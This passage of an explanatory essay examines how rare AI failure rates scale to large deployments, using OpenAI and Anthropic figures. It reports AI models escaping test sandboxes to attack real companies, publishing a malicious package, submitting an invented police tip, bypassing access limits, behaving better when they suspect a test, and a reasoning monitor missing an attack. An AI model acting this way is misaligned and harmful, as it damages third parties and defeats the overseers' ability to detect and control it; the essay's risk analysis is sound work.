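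These are mostly counts of times ChatGPT could have responded badly. To find the number of bad responses, we would also need to know how often it responds badly. OpenAI estimates that an update cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real traffic, but does not give the rate before or after. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model's responses met the standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the other 9% doesn't apply to average traffic, and we can't multiply it by 1.2 million people to conclude that 108,000 people a week get a bad response.

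A weekly figure also leaves the yearly figure very uncertain unless we know how often the same people reappear. The yearly share of users showing signs of suicidal planning would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week. For a fixed group of 800 million users, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 62 million people.

Anthropic has published failure rates from real use, along with a warning about scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values or lead the user to act against them. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion or write every message the user sends to a romantic partner. Another Claude model rated the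 conversations, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings.

| Severe potential for | Rate | Implied number in 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | About 710 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Sharma and colleagues write that even low rates "translate to meaningful absolute numbers". Anthropic says in its summary of the study that a very low rate still affects a substantial number of people, but doesn't estimate how many there. The Decoder gives a figure of about 76,000 conversations a day for a service as widely used as ChatGPT. A rate of 1 in 1,300 would produce that many among about 100 million daily conversations if ChatGPT's users and answers resemble Claude's.

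The number of people affected is harder to estimate than the number of conversations. If each conversation had an independent 1-in-1,300 chance of being severe, someone who has 300 conversations a year would have a 21% chance of at least one severe case. But according to Anthropic, these cases mostly involve people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on personal decisions. The severe conversations are therefore probably concentrated among fewer people than they would be if the chances were independent, and many users who mainly write code have almost no risk.

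Other safety publications state risks in forms that are harder to scale up. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". This judgement covers the models' whole deployment, so it may already allow for the number of uses, but readers can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

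System cards, the safety documents that developers release with new models, can be more precise. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates from automated monitoring. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Over a billion completions, that would mean up to 100,000 cases of the first behaviour and 2,000 of the second. If an agent needs 100 completions to finish a task, and the completions are independent, a 0.01% risk per completion becomes a risk of about 1% per task.

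None of this shows what evaluators believe. A company may leave out counts to keep its usage figures private, or because a percentage stays useful when the number of users changes. Readers who don't multiply the failure rate by the number of uses may still underestimate the problem, even if the evaluators did not. A form that lists the planned number of uses and the expected number of failures would help those readers, whatever the company's reason for leaving out the counts.

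### Seven runs in 481 million

Anthropic's incident reports from 2026 do give both the number of incidents and the number of trials. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In six of 141,006 runs, the models broke into the systems of real organisations. In four of those six, they attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

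In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, and a much wider search that found no others of similar severity. It also recreated one of the incidents in a simulation to see how often models would take a severely harmful action. The same behaviour now had three very different rates:

| Where Anthropic looked | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity runs with possible internet access (July) | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
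| Transcripts of many kinds (September) | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | About 80% |

The chance that a transcript picked at random from Anthropic's records contains such an attack is 1 in 69 million. The chance that Claude Mythos 5 does something severely harmful when it can't solve the exercise by permitted means, but can reach outside systems, is closer to 80%. If users started giving models many tasks of this kind, an evaluator who multiplied the first figure by the number of future uses would badly underestimate the danger. Applying the 80% to all uses would overestimate it by a far larger factor.

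A third report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed in October and describes four kinds of less serious behaviour: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a web tool's limits. The form was a police tip page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the information the model submitted was invented. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

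Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it had reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Readers can't work out a failure rate from four categories of examples, let alone an expected number of failures in deployment. The review was still going on, so Anthropic may not have had final figures. It plans to report new cases as it finds them.

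### Other reasons to expect too few failures

The cybersecurity incidents apparently surprised Anthropic because its tests had not covered situations like them, not because anyone had misjudged how a small risk accumulates. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Running the existing tests a million more times would not have filled that gap. The rule of three would have given a reassuringly low bound on the failure rate, but only for the situations tested. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in deployment.

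Testing each situation only once can also mislead. In the July incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic saw this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the repeats. The good outcome in July may have been luck, and a count of observed failures would have recorded a success in a situation where the model usually failed.

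More repetitions take more money and time. The runs in these incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A developer would need 300,000 clean ten-hour runs, or about 340 years of running time, to bring the 95% bound down to 1 in 100,000. Running 1,000 at a time would still take four months, and by then the developer might have a newer model to test.

Reviewers can also overlook failures that do occur. The July review missed a group of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. In the September search, a first scan looked for signs such as web addresses and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to read. Claude would never have seen any incident that this scan missed. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack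 because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor took this as true.

User feedback cannot replace such reviews. In the disempowerment study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on distorted values or advice, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore see few signs that users were acting on false beliefs.

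Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. According to the financial news site Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being tested and generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic described the effect on alignment-related actions as moderate and did not think the effect was hiding important problems, partly because it also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in trial deployments. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses when it detects no test and once in 100,000 when it does, even a very large test that it detects will give a failure rate ten times lower than the rate in ordinary use.

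Careful calculation doesn't rule out underestimates either. The log-normal fit put the risk of the worst query too low in 72% of forecasts, even though the arithmetic was correct, because the curve was wrong for the most extreme queries.

Finally, developers have commercial reasons to prefer low estimates. The Decoder describes OpenAI as trying to balance users' psychological safety against intense pressure to grow and find paying customers. Rijo notes that Anthropic investigated its own products in the October report and that nobody had independently verified the cases. These are good reasons to want outside review, but they are not evidence that any particular estimate is too low. Anthropic published the incidents and agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the earlier ones.

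The explanation matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A formula can help an evaluator who neglects the number of uses. It can't help an evaluator whose tests leave out the dangerous situation, or a manager who would rather not know the risk.

### The case that evaluators get it right

Evaluators can calculate the risk instead of trusting their intuition. The at-least-one formula fits in one spreadsheet cell, and the expected number of failures takes a single multiplication. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have built methods to forecast failures in deployments much larger than their tests, so at least some people there understand the problem very well. But they may not be typical, because people who write papers on forecasting rare failures are less likely than most to forget about them. The people who decide whether to release a model may have read only a summary.

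Evaluators may also overestimate how often a model fails. They often choose test prompts because earlier models failed on them, and automated graders raise false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, screening a million people will find 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flag about 10,000 who are healthy. Counting every flag as a case would overestimate the rate of the disease about a hundredfold.

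Safeguards can also make failures rarer in deployment than in testing. The models in the cybersecurity incidents ran without some of the protections Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the filters on one released model would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. It considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to break into a system. Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated tests, but only after stating that the setting was simulated, so the rate in real settings could be quite different.

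An evaluator might also have good reasons to pay little attention to the probability of at least one failure. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a chatbot receives more than 900 billion prompts a year. Any failure that occurs more often than once in 300 billion prompts has at least a 95% chance of happening within the year. Nearly every failure a test could detect is therefore almost certain to happen, so this probability doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. The expected number of failures and their severity are more useful. A slightly rude answer once in 10,000 prompts would occur 250,000 times a day and might still matter less than a single successful attack on a hospital's computers.

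According to Rijo, Anthropic first looked for other incidents as severe as the cybersecurity attacks, found none, and only then widened the review to milder behaviour.

When a single failure would be a catastrophe, the probability of at least one failure matters most. At the same volume, a failure that happens once in a trillion prompts has a 60% chance of occurring at least once in a year. Evaluators who care most about severity therefore have the strongest reason to calculate this probability correctly, but the calculation requires the failure rate, which is hardest to measure when failures are so rare.
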